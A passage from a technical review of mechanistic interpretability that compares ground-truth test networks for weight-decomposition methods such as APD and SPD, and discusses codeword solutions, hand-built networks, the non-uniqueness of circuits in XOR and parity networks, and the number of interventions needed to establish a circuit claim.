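The experiments agree with the calculation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and each time the network handled all 100 features about equally well. In the fourth-power network, an active positive feature produces about 0.81 times the correct output, close to the calculated 0.82. The naive solution's loss is about 28 times this network's. The calculation gives a factor of nearly 90, but it leaves out uneven leaks and inputs with several active features.

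### A codeword for each feature

The entries of the trained $W_{\text{in}}$ fall into two separate groups, one around 0.34 and one around −0.02. Each feature has large entries at five to seven neurons, a set that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When a feature is positive, the neurons in its codeword activate, and the ReLU sets the slightly negative signals at the other neurons to zero.

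The output matrix is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix: the cosine similarity between the output matrix and this pseudoinverse, both flattened into vectors, is 0.996. A pseudoinverse is the matrix that comes closest to undoing another when no exact inverse exists.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the codeword identifies the feature by moving the neuron activities that feature $i$ produces to the neurons in feature $j$'s codeword. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length. The largest output was always $j$, so the readout depends far more on which neurons are active than on their exact activities.

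They also trained a version with the original embedding into 1,000 dimensions. Its codewords had the same lengths and nearly the same entries, and it passed 99.9% of the swap tests. A larger network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its error over all features, but they did not check whether it used codewords.

### Why these codewords and not others

If we know the codewords, three numbers are enough to rebuild most of the network: one value for the large entries of $W_{\text{in}}$, one for the small entries and a scale for the pseudoinverse. The rebuilt network has 1.13 times the trained network's loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then replaced the trained codewords with designed ones and fitted the three numbers again:

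| Codewords | Values in $W_{\text{in}}$ | $W_{\text{out}}$ | Loss relative to trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 5 neurons each | Two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Designed, 5 neurons each, small overlaps | Two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| From the trained network | Two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| From the trained network | Two values | Trained freely | 1.06 |
| From the trained network | Fitted one by one | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
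| From the trained network | As trained | As trained | 1.00 |

In the designed code with a loss of 1.12, every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. Neurons were also swapped between codewords at random, and only swaps that did not increase the overlaps between codewords were kept. Small overlaps matter because two features that share neurons leak into each other's outputs.

Counting pairs of neurons may explain why five neurons per feature worked best. Longer codewords make each shared neuron less important, but they also contain more pairs. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs. A codeword of length five contains 10 pairs, so 100 codewords contain 1,000, which leaves room for a code in which no two codewords share more than one neuron. At length six, 100 codewords contain 1,500 pairs, so at least two codewords must share a pair.

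The task treats all features alike, so it cannot determine which feature gets which codeword. Exchanging the codewords of two features changes which outputs the leaks go to but not the loss, just as the twelve arrangements of features around the pentagon all had the same loss. The designed codes show that the task also only loosely constrains the set of codewords. We can therefore describe what good solutions have in common (short codewords, evenly shared neurons and small overlaps) much better than we can explain why training reached this particular one.

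A general measure of how efficiently the features share the neurons does not narrow the choice either. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, study the lowest possible average squared leak for $F$ features in $d$ dimensions, measured relative to the wanted output:

$$\frac{F-d}{d(F-1)} .$$

For 100 features and 50 neurons, the limit is $1/99$, as in the calculation above. Across 400 small networks, training with the fourth power came within 0.02% of the limit, while training with squared error gave leaks at least 18 times as large. But random directions also came within 0.05% of the limit, so coming close to it is not evidence that training found a special arrangement. Random codewords can still have a high fourth-power loss, as in the table, because this loss depends mainly on the largest leaks, while the limit applies to the average leak.

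Part of the trained network remains unexplained. The large entries of $W_{\text{in}}$ are not all equal, and forcing them to be equal raises the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller entries, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the entries for a designed code in which every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, the values varied almost as much. They also can't fully explain how the trained output matrix differs from a pseudoinverse.

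### What a decomposition of this network should return

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the network as a ground truth for testing APD, SPD and other methods, but their paper contains no such test. The test would require a known correct answer, which knowing the codewords does not fully provide.

The expected subcomponents of $W_{\text{in}}$ are its 100 columns, one per feature. As with the original network, finding them would reveal little about what the neurons compute.

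The codewords help settle whether to treat $W_{\text{out}}$ as a single component of rank 50 or as 50 columns, one per neuron, which was unclear in the original network. An input with one positive feature activates only about 5.5 neurons, so it needs only about 5.5 columns. Describing these columns takes $5.5\,(\log_2 50 + \alpha) \approx 31 + 5.5\alpha$ bits, where $\alpha$ is the number of bits for one strength. Describing the undivided matrix takes $50\alpha$ bits, which is more when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.7 bits.

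We could also split $W_{\text{out}}$ into its 100 rows, each of which writes to a single output. Combining row $j$ with column $j$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ would give one component per feature, which is probably the intended decomposition for compressed computation. The rows add up to $W_{\text{out}}$, and an input with one active feature needs only one of them if we ignore the leaks.

Whether we can ignore the leaks depends on how we measure the change in the output. Removing the other 99 rows removes all the leaks, whose squares add up to at least the square of the wanted output. This is a serious change by squared error, but measured by fourth powers it can be as little as 1% of the wanted output. Squared error therefore rules out the rows and leaves the neuron columns, whereas the rows, which are sparser, can be acceptable under the fourth-power measure. We have to state which measure a test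 on this network uses before we can call either answer correct.

### Another network that learned codewords

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, found a similar solution to a different task at about the same time. The input to his small ReLU network is a weighted sum of vectors representing a few tokens drawn at random from a large vocabulary. Whatever the weights, the network has to give each of these tokens the same probability and all other tokens zero probability.

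A Bloom filter is a data structure that stores a set by marking several positions for each member. An item passes the membership test if all its positions are marked. Members always pass, but a non-member also passes if its positions were all marked for other items.

The trained network seems to work in much the same way. Its input weights assign each token a small set of neurons, and its output weights use exactly the same sets. The hidden layer evens out the signals so every neuron in the chosen tokens' sets is about equally active. The network's mistakes also fit this account. It occasionally gave an extra token roughly the same probability as the correct ones, and in the cases Gibson examined, the correct tokens' sets together covered the extra token's whole set.

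He also wrote down weights that implement a Bloom filter exactly and compared them with the trained ones. The trained weights vary in size, while his are constant. His analysis does not explain why the trained network's probabilities are so close to equal, and he calls it incomplete. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that the unexplained parts of the two networks are almost the same.

They describe Gibson's network as the first toy model of computation in superposition to arise through training. However, *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) made a similar claim earlier. It reports complete mechanistic interpretations of several small trained networks whose features share neurons, based on analysing the weight matrices as codes.

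### When training departs from the design

The researchers worked out the mechanism in both of these networks after training. When researchers have a mechanism in mind before training, the network may learn a different one.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute every pairwise AND of 100 inputs. Three inputs are 1 at a time and the rest are 0, and for each of the 4,950 pairs the network has to output 1 if both inputs are 1. His standard network had 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a linear readout. Hänni and colleagues had already published a construction for this problem in which each neuron has weight 1 on a small random subset of the inputs and weight 0 on the rest.

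Training found a dense solution instead. Every neuron reads every input, with a weight of about 0.1 in roughly three quarters of cases and about −0.25 in the rest. For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups:

- A: both weights are 0.1.
- B1: only the first input has the weight 0.1.
- B2: only the second input has the weight 0.1.
- C: both weights are −0.25.

Write A, B1, B2 and C for the output of a typical neuron in each group. The readout approximates

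$$4\,(A + C - B1 - B2).$$

Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the other inputs contribute nothing. If both inputs of the pair are 1, neurons in A output 0.25 and all others output 0, so the result is 1. If only the first input is 1, neurons in A and B1 output 0.15, and these outputs cancel. If neither is 1, all four groups output 0.05, and these outputs also cancel. In practice the other inputs add noise, but the readout reduces it by averaging over many neurons in each group.

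Each neuron thus contributes to all 4,950 outputs. This was true even when the network had as many neurons as pairs, enough to give each AND its own. A test designed to find a separate group of neurons for each AND would not suit this network, because it has no such groups.

Newgas argues that the dense solution wins because averaging over more neurons reduces the noise. By his approximate calculation, the variance of the dense solution's error grows like $s^2/d$ for $s$ active inputs and $d$ neurons, compared with $s/(\sqrt d \log^2 m)$ for the sparse construction with $m$ inputs. This comparison of growth rates may reveal little about the network he trained. In the sparse construction, a neuron connects to each input with probability $\log^2 m/\sqrt d$, which is about 0.67 for 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons with natural logarithms, so the construction would not be sparse at this size either.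 Newgas also mentions weight decay, which favours spreading a computation over many small weights.

The exact input weights again matter little. When Newgas froze them at random values and trained only the rest of the network, he got a similar pattern in the readout. Two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor.

In the second example, training combined the designers' solution with one they had not thought of. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a network that must decide whether a first name and a last name belong to the same one of eight famous athletes. The designers' solution uses six neurons. Each athlete is assigned three neurons, and each neuron is shared by four athletes. A neuron outputs 1 only if both names belong to athletes assigned to it. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, which is above the threshold of 2.5, but "Peyton Ruth"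 activates only the two that Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth share.

They then trained a network with six neurons, expecting it to have little room for any other solution. A couple of neurons did work as designed, but others formed pairs that recognise wrong combinations. In such a pair, each first name adds a number and the matching last name subtracts it:

$$\text{Peyton} = 2,\quad \text{Manning} = -2,\quad \text{Babe} = 1,\quad \text{Ruth} = -1 .$$

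If $s$ is the sum for the two names, one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and the other $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$. For "Peyton Manning" the sum is 0, so neither neuron activates. For "Peyton Ruth" it is 1, so one neuron activates and counts against the pair. Two neurons can handle any number of athletes, provided no two share a name. The designers had not anticipated this much smaller solution, and anyone grading with an answer key based on their design would have marked a correct description of the trained network as wrong.

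### Writing the weights by hand

Researchers can avoid such surprises by setting the weights themselves. Braun and colleagues trained the target networks in their main APD experiments, but also studied a hand-coded network in an appendix. Tracr, a compiler released by DeepMind researchers in 2023, automates this by translating programs in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, instead consists of transformers trained under extra constraints that tie their internal states to a chosen circuit.

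We know what algorithm a hand-built network runs, but that doesn't determine how to divide its weights into components. For example, the input matrix of the hand-built six-neuron athlete network splits into six rank-one pieces, one for each neuron. It also splits into eight, one for each athlete, where each piece reads the athlete's first and last names and writes to that athlete's three neurons. Both sets add up exactly to the matrix.

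Suppose that the output is the score before the threshold. A famous pair activates three neurons, so it needs three neuron pieces but only one athlete piece. A wrong combination activates only the neurons that the two athletes share, which is about 1.29 on average. It needs both athletes' pieces unless they share no neurons, which gives an average of about 1.71. Which set is sparser therefore depends on the data:

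| Inputs | Neuron pieces needed | Athlete pieces needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 combinations equally often | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| Half famous pairs, half wrong combinations | 2.14 | 1.36 |

The two sets are equally sparse when about 18% of the inputs are famous pairs. If only the final verdict counts as the output, wrong combinations need no pieces, since removing pieces can only lower the score. The athlete pieces are then sparser for any mixture of inputs. A designer using this network as a test therefore has to specify the data and the output as well as the weights.

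### Why results on hand-built networks may not transfer

Hand-built weights tend to contain exact values that training would not produce, which can make a method look worse or better than it is. In the subtractive pair of neurons, for example, the two names in "Peyton Manning" contribute 2 and −2, which sum to zero. Both are needed, because removing either one makes a neuron respond. But APD estimates their importance from gradients, and standard software sets the slope of a ReLU to zero when its input is exactly zero, so both attributions are zero in the hand-built version. If training left the sum at 0.001 instead, one of the neurons would be slightly active and both attributions would be close to their correct size of 2.

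Conversely, a method that relies on a clear gap between used and unused weights might succeed on a hand-built network and fail on a trained one, where the unused weights are small but not zero. Researchers could check this directly with the fourth-power network, because they can build the three-number copy with the trained network's own codewords. If a method succeeded on the copy and failed on the original, the cause would have to be the irregularities that the copy leaves out.

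Hand-built networks also contain only solutions that someone has thought of. Newgas's dense circuit and the subtractive neurons were new to the people who trained the networks, so a benchmark designed beforehand would probably have contained neither.

### A task with one expected circuit

Another option is to choose a task that leaves training little freedom over which mechanism the network learns. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) trained a small transformer on 64-token sequences in which a special marker appears twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The network has to predict the token that followed the first marker.

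A transformer moves information between positions through attention. In each attention head, the query and key matrices determine which earlier positions a token receives information from, and the value matrix determines what information it receives. This network has two layers with one head each. According to Christensen and Smith, it can solve the task only in two steps. First, the token after the first marker attends to that marker and stores the information that it follows a marker. Then the final marker attends to the token with this stored information and copies that token. Interpretability researchers call this an induction circuit.

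Christensen and Smith decomposed the trained network with a modified version of SPD, in which the networks that predict causal importance can see the other tokens in the sequence. SPD found a single subcomponent in each of five of the six query, key and value matrices, and these subcomponents were needed mostly at the positions involved in the two steps. In the second layer's value matrix it found 11, of which about five were needed at a time. Their explanation is that the second step has to pass on which of 128 possible tokens followed the marker, and a single direction cannot carry that information clearly enough.

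The decomposed network's predictions were almost the same as the original's. Its attention pattern was also nearly the same in the second layer (divergence 0.002) but differed considerably in the first (0.385), possibly because the original first layer makes every token attend to the one before it. The task needs this at only one position, and the decomposition was trained only on the final prediction, so SPD could drop the behaviour everywhere else without increasing its loss. It would then have found only the part of the first layer's behaviour that the task uses.

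Christensen and Smith acknowledge that the ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations. SPD trains its subcomponents to pass ablation tests, so passing those tests is only limited independent evidence that they are the network's real mechanisms.

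## Counting every explanation of a very small network

Finding one good decomposition of a network does not rule out others. If a network has only a few neurons, researchers can list every candidate explanation, test each one and count how many pass. The studies that do this mostly list circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that reproduce the network's behaviour without the rest.

### Two circuits for the same function

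Exclusive or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. We can build a network that computes it with four hidden neurons:

$$P = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad Q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad R = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),\quad S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The network adds these up to a score, $P + Q + R - 2S$, and answers 1 if the score is above ½.

| Input | P | Q | R | S | Score | Answer |
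|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four neurons have 16 subsets. If we set the neurons outside a subset to zero, six still give the right answer on every input: {P, Q}, {R, S}, {P, Q, S}, {P, R, S}, {Q, R, S} and the full set. The two smallest have no neuron in common and work differently. P and Q each detect one of the two cases in which the answer is 1. R counts the active inputs, and S cancels the count when both are active.

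Requiring the smallest circuit narrows the six candidates to two but does not settle which is right. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several grades of minimality. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single element breaks it, subset-minimal if removing any group of elements breaks it, and cardinally minimal if no valid circuit has fewer elements. The first two differ when a circuit contains two elements that cancel each other. In the XOR network, {P, Q} and {R, S} meet all three definitions, and the other four circuits meet none.

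*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves a related result for an even simpler system. Two internal nodes A and B both copy an input X, and the output is "A or B". Either node alone is enough to produce the output, and no preference that treats A and B alike can select one of them. Testing interventions on single nodes leaves only one explanation, {A, B}, which includes all the internal nodes. For example, if X is 0 and we set B to 1, the full system outputs 1, but the circuit {A} outputs 0 because it does not contain B.

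### Two ways to search for an explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions such as XOR and enumerated their explanations under two search strategies.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A circuit passes if it makes no errors on any input. An interpretation treats each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, with some of its activation values standing for "true" and the others for "false". This mapping must be consistent, meaning that the gates give the right results on every input.

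One circuit can have several consistent interpretations. In the circuit {P, Q}, the two neurons are never active together, so we never see what the output gate would do if they were, and we can call it either an "or" gate or an "exclusive or" gate. We can also let an active neuron stand for "false" instead of "true" and change the gates to match. Two readings for P, two for Q and two possible output gates give eight interpretations.

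The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for where the network implements it. For example, an algorithm for XOR might compute $u$ = "$x_1$ and not $x_2$" and $v$ = "$x_2$ and not $x_1$", and then return "$u$ or $v$". We might guess that neuron P represents $u$.

An interchange intervention tests this guess. We run the network on a base input, but give P the value it has on a second input, the donor. We do the same to $u$ in the algorithm and compare the two answers. The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of cases in which the answers agree.

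Our guess about P is right for 13 of the 16 pairs of base and donor. It is wrong when the base is (1, 0) and the donor is any other input. The algorithm then outputs 0, but the network still outputs 1 because R keeps the score above ½. The circuit {P, Q} passes the first strategy's test even though P does not play the role of $u$ in the intact network.

### How many explanations pass

In one network trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that compute XOR without errors. With the second strategy, they found 159 valid mappings between an algorithm and the network.

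When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to about 3,700 for the second. Fewer explanations passed when they trained a network on several functions at once.

A rough counting argument accounts for both trends. A network with $N$ removable parts has $2^N$ subsets, but there are only 16 functions from two Boolean inputs to one Boolean output. With 10 parts, an average of 64 subsets compute each function, and with 20 parts the average is 65,536. A second output raises the number of possible functions to 256, which lowers the average for 10 parts from 64 to 4. The subsets are not spread evenly across the functions, so this argument explains the direction of the trends but not the exact counts.

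A large count can also make the explanations seem more different than they are. Four of the six circuits in the XOR example are a smaller valid circuit plus one or two unnecessary neurons.

In larger networks, researchers can enumerate only some of the possibilities. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Here too, more than one subset can be sufficient, and alternatives are more common when the model's confidence in its answer is low. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. A search that finds different circuits for different kinds of input can therefore wrongly suggest that the model has a specialised mechanism for each.

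*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The proof resembles the counting argument above. The number of subsets grows so fast with model size that some very different subsets must produce nearly the same output. The small difference in output does not change the model's decision if that decision has some margin.

### Thirty networks that compute parity

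*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits across 30 recurrent networks trained on the same task. Each network reads six bits one at a time and, after each bit, outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd. Between steps, it keeps only the values of its six hidden units. All 30 networks solve the task perfectly.

He and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out which units carry the parity. For example, a network reads 101, which has an even number of ones, and separately reads 100, which has an odd number. We copy the values of some hidden units from the second run into the first, and the network then reads 011. Because 011 has an even number of ones, it leaves the parity unchanged, so the final answer should be "odd" if the copied units carry the parity and "even" if they do not. They calculated how often each of the 64 subsets of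 units passed this test across all 512 combinations of three three-bit strings.

The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest subset with a success rate above 90%. It was two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one. Networks that perform the task perfectly can therefore differ in how many units carry the answer. In one network, the circuit size also fell from four to three during training while accuracy stayed at 100%.

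These numbers describe differences between networks, not alternative circuits within one network. But He and colleagues also report alternative circuits in a network whose weights lie between two saved stages of training. Three subsets of at most three units passed, with success rates of 94.0%, 93.2% and 90.2%. A threshold of 93.5% would have left only one, so whether the circuit is unique depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

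Enumeration sometimes finds a single smallest circuit. He and colleagues also studied six language models of the GPT-2 family on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They tested which attention heads carry the answer. The original GPT-2 small needed three heads. In each of five models that differed only in their random seed, two heads were enough, and exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs passed. The smallest circuit is therefore unique in each of these five models, although larger sets of heads also pass.

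### How many experiments a claim requires

When there are too many inputs to test them all, researchers have to estimate success rates from a sample. He et al. prove how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism while keeping the chance of asserting a false claim below a level $\alpha$, such as 5%.

The answer depends on the information distance $D^*$. This is the average amount of evidence per trial, under the best choice of experiments, that separates the true mechanism from the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false. If $D^* = 0$, no number of trials is enough. This happens, for instance, when two networks with different internals produce the same outputs and the experiment records only outputs. If $D^* > 0$, any test that is certain to establish the claim eventually needs at least

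$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average. The theorem also shows that a suitable test comes close to this minimum when $\alpha$ is very small.

For the claim that some set of at most $k$ units has a success rate above $\tau$, only the best set matters. If its success rate is $\tau + \Delta$, then

$$D^* \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{2\tau(1-\tau)},$$

so halving the gap $\Delta$ makes the claim about four times as expensive to establish. For one of the parity networks, with $\tau = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, He and colleagues report these numbers:

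| Gap between best set and threshold | Minimum average number of trials | Median number their test needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 293 | 1,280 |
| 0.01 | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.0025 | 85,600 | 328,000 |

Showing that no smaller set is sufficient takes more work, because a researcher has to rule out every smaller set, and the minimum work for each one adds up. In tests on language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues needed on the order of 1,000 interventions to rule out all single heads, and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out all pairs.

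The same reasoning applies to a claim of uniqueness, which requires that one set passes and every other candidate fails. For the three rival sets above and a threshold of 93.5%, the formula gives a minimum of about 14,000 trials for the set that passes and 41,000 for its closest rival. Showing at the 5% level that only one set passes would therefore take at least 55,000 trials.

A common shortcut is to measure every candidate on the same small sample and report any that exceed the threshold. In the GPT-2 models, with 100 prompts, this procedure accepted a claim 38% of the time when its true value was half a percentage point below the threshold. A researcher could therefore count rival circuits that do not actually pass. Calculating the result exactly over all inputs, which is possible in a very small network, avoids this problem.

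### From subsets of neurons to sums of weights

These studies test whether a subset of units is enough to produce the behaviour. They do not apply the stricter criteria for a sparse decomposition, which require the parts to add up to the network's weights and the network to keep working whichever combination of unneeded parts is removed. Applying stricter criteria could leave fewer explanations.

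In the XOR network, the second requirement rules out {P, Q}, one of the two smallest circuits. This circuit treats R and S as unneeded, but removing S while keeping R gives a score of 2 and the wrong answer on the input (1, 1). The circuit {R, S} meets the requirement because restoring P, Q or both never changes the answer.

But a decomposition divides weights, not neurons, and this lets {P, Q} back in. Write the output weights of P, Q, R and S as a row, $(1, 1, 1, -2)$. We can split this row in at least two ways:

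$$(1, 1, 1, -2) = (2, 2, 0, 0) + (-1, -1, 1, -2),$$

$$(1, 1, 1, -2) = (0, 0, 2, -4) + (1, 1, -1, 2).$$

In the first split, the first part uses only P and Q, with doubled weights, and reproduces the full score on all four inputs. The second part contributes exactly zero on each. In the second split, R and S produce the full score and the remainder contributes zero. Both splits add up to the original weights and consist of rank-one subcomponents. Both need one subcomponent when the score is 2 and none when it is 0, and in both we can remove any fraction of the unneeded subcomponents without changing the score.

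The undivided row and infinitely many mixtures of the two splits meet the criteria just as well. A penalty on the size of the weights would single out one of these, but the result would depend on the arbitrary scale of the neurons. At the current scale, the smallest useful part is about $(1.43, 1.43, 0.57, -1.14)$, which mixes both circuits.

All these decompositions differ only in how they treat a combination of neuron values that is always zero. We could therefore regard them as equivalent, but that would leave open which neurons compute the answer. By Méloux and colleagues' standard, the two splits conflict because they describe different algorithms in different parts of the network.

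The ambiguity arises because the four Boolean inputs produce only three different nonzero sets of neuron values, too few to determine four weights. If the inputs could take any value between 0 and 1, the two circuits would no longer always give the same result. At (½, ½), P and Q contribute 0 to the score while R and S contribute 1. The remainder in either split would then affect the output, and only the undivided row would need a single subcomponent on almost every input. The decomposition would be unique, but it would combine the two circuits instead of isolating one.

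The large counts for Boolean networks therefore do not carry over directly to toy networks with continuous inputs. For the pentagon network, the criteria select the five column matrices under the assumptions given earlier. Researchers cannot check by enumeration whether a weight decomposition is unique, because a matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. They need to prove uniqueness for each kind of network, or disprove it by finding a second decomposition that meets the same criteria.

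### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues question whether interpretability needs unique explanations. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do or helps people control it, and several explanations can meet this standard at once. Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria, and checking an explanation against several kinds of evidence, for those who think that understanding requires a single explanation.

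How well the pragmatic view works depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a smaller network with the same answers can use either {P, Q} or {R, S}. But someone who wants to stop the network from computing XOR, and knows only about {P, Q}, would remove those two neurons and find that every answer stays the same.

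## What agreement with a ground truth shows about a method

What a match with the ground truth tells us about a decomposition method depends on where this answer key came from.

### Four kinds of answer key

The ground truth can be the mechanism that the designer intended the network to learn. A match then normally means that training produced this mechanism and the method found it. A mismatch doesn't show whether training or the method failed. In the athlete network, for example, even a correct decomposition would have differed from the design because of the unexpected subtractive pairs. A method's result could also match the design and be wrong, if the network never learned the intended mechanism.

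Researchers who write a network's weights by hand know which algorithm it runs. If a method's result matches that algorithm, the method can find it, at least in unusually tidy weights. A mismatch is stronger evidence against the method here than it would be in a trained network, but it isn't decisive, because there may be more than one reasonable way to split the weights, as in the hand-built athlete network.

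A separate analysis of the trained network can also provide the ground truth. For the fourth-power network, the codewords might serve this purpose. A match then means that two analyses agree, which is more convincing the less they have in common. If they disagree, either one may be wrong.

Lastly, the key may be the decomposition that best meets stated criteria, as the pentagon's five column matrices do under the assumptions of the uniqueness derivation. A match shows that the method's search succeeded. After a mismatch, we can calculate the method's loss for both decompositions. If the key has the lower loss, the optimiser failed to find the best solution. If the returned decomposition has the lower loss, the key does not minimise the loss function, as with SPD's importance loss in the network with opposite pairs. If the losses are equal, the loss function does not distinguish between the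 two decompositions.

### The circularity objection

Braun and colleagues justified the pentagon's ground truth by the same properties that APD searches for. When APD returns the column matrices, we learn that the search works, but not that the properties identify mechanisms. Someone who believed that mechanisms were singular vectors could use the SVD as the ground truth, and any standard SVD program would match it perfectly.

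One reply is that the criteria are meant to define what a mechanism is. Bushnaq and colleagues say they start without strong presuppositions about mechanisms, and they call components that meet all four criteria "strong candidates" for the ground truth. If the criteria are a definition, a method only has to recover the parts that meet them. But the definition could still be a bad one, because it might pick out parts that don't help anyone predict or change what the network does.

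In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) doubt one of the criteria, that the weights of a network's mechanisms always sum to the network's weights. In their example, a network stores two features in opposite directions along a single dimension, and the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this. If we count the doubling of each feature as a separate mechanism, each mechanism needs a weight of 2. These sum to 4, but the network's weight is 2, so the mechanisms' weights combine more like a maximum than a sum. Calling the shared weight a single component avoids the problem, but Olah and colleagues find this less natural when features share their weights only partly. A test can't settle this disagreement if its ground truth assumes additivity.

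### Testing the criteria independently

We can test the criteria with experiments that the method's loss doesn't include. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) did this by decomposing a 12-layer language model on just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". An ordinary decomposition reproduced the model's output on both prompts, but removing its subcomponents strongly affected the model's output on unrelated text. The two prompts use only a few directions in the model's hidden layers, so they didn't constrain what the subcomponents did in the other directions.

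Targeted parameter decomposition (tPD) also trains on general text and puts everything the prompts don't use into a remainder. Some of the resulting subcomponents affected only one of the two completions, and removing them erased that completion with almost no effect elsewhere.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then picked two pairs of subcomponents, each with one for "np" and one for "pd", and swapped the directions that the two subcomponents in each pair write to. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The decomposition wasn't trained for such swaps, so their success is independent evidence that these subcomponents link each prompt to its completion. However, they tried only these two pairs, and both completions are short memorised sequences, which they consider relatively easy to edit.

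In another experiment by Vigouroux and Sharkey, the criteria failed. They trained a small transformer to copy a number, and during training they switched off each of its two attention layers 40% of the time, always keeping at least one on. Training therefore had to put a working copy mechanism in both layers. This ground truth comes from the training procedure, not from the criteria. When they decomposed the network, the result was missing many of the attention subcomponents.

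The loss follows from the criteria. As long as one copy mechanism is intact, removing any part of the other preserves the output, so the minimality criterion favors leaving the other out. Someone who wanted to erase the copying ability would need to know about both. Vigouroux and Sharkey note that no current parameter decomposition method solves this problem, and they also found preliminary signs of the problem in a language model.

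Researchers can also test an objective without running a search, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did for circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing all signals from outside it and measuring how close the output probabilities stay to the full model's. Geng and colleagues took known circuits, including ten from InterpBench, and created rivals of equal size by swapping some of their parts for others. They then checked whether the better-scoring circuit also gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts.

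The circuit with the better score was often the worse one. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the worse of two altered circuits scored better in 0.7% to 16.3% of comparisons, depending on the task. Errors could be much more common when the signals were replaced with zeros. On one InterpBench task, this gave the wrong ranking in 71.7% of comparisons with the known mechanism, and the circuit with the better score was on average 61 percentage points worse. Even a perfect search for the highest score could therefore end at the wrong circuit. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the unusual signals that the circuit receives during the test. When they restored selected original signals in 100 of the persistent errors, 96 of the rankings reversed.

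Some of these errors are expected because the score compares whole probability distributions, while the check counts only final answers. With signals from other prompts, the average difference between the two circuits was below 5 points in twelve of the fourteen tasks. The check also relies on ablation, so it measures behaviour and doesn't directly identify the mechanism. But the same design would suit parameter decomposition. Researchers could alter a known decomposition by hand and test whether the method's loss ranks the altered versions correctly.

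### The same outputs from a different computation

A method can reconstruct a layer's outputs well without identifying the mechanism that produces them. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note from Anthropic, demonstrates this with a transcoder, a sparse substitute for a network layer, trained to predict the layer's output from its input. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input $x_i$ with two neurons, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. When trained on random sparse inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons.

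Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated input $p$ had 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now learned a unit that detected $p$ and produced the whole output for it, although the original layer has no such unit.

We can build a small version by hand. Take only the first three positions and inputs between 0 and 1, so that the original layer uses one neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, for each output. The substitute computes

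$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2),$$

and likewise for the other two outputs. All three outputs share the last term, which is the memorising unit.

| Input | Original output | Neurons active | Substitute's output | Units active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
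| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 |

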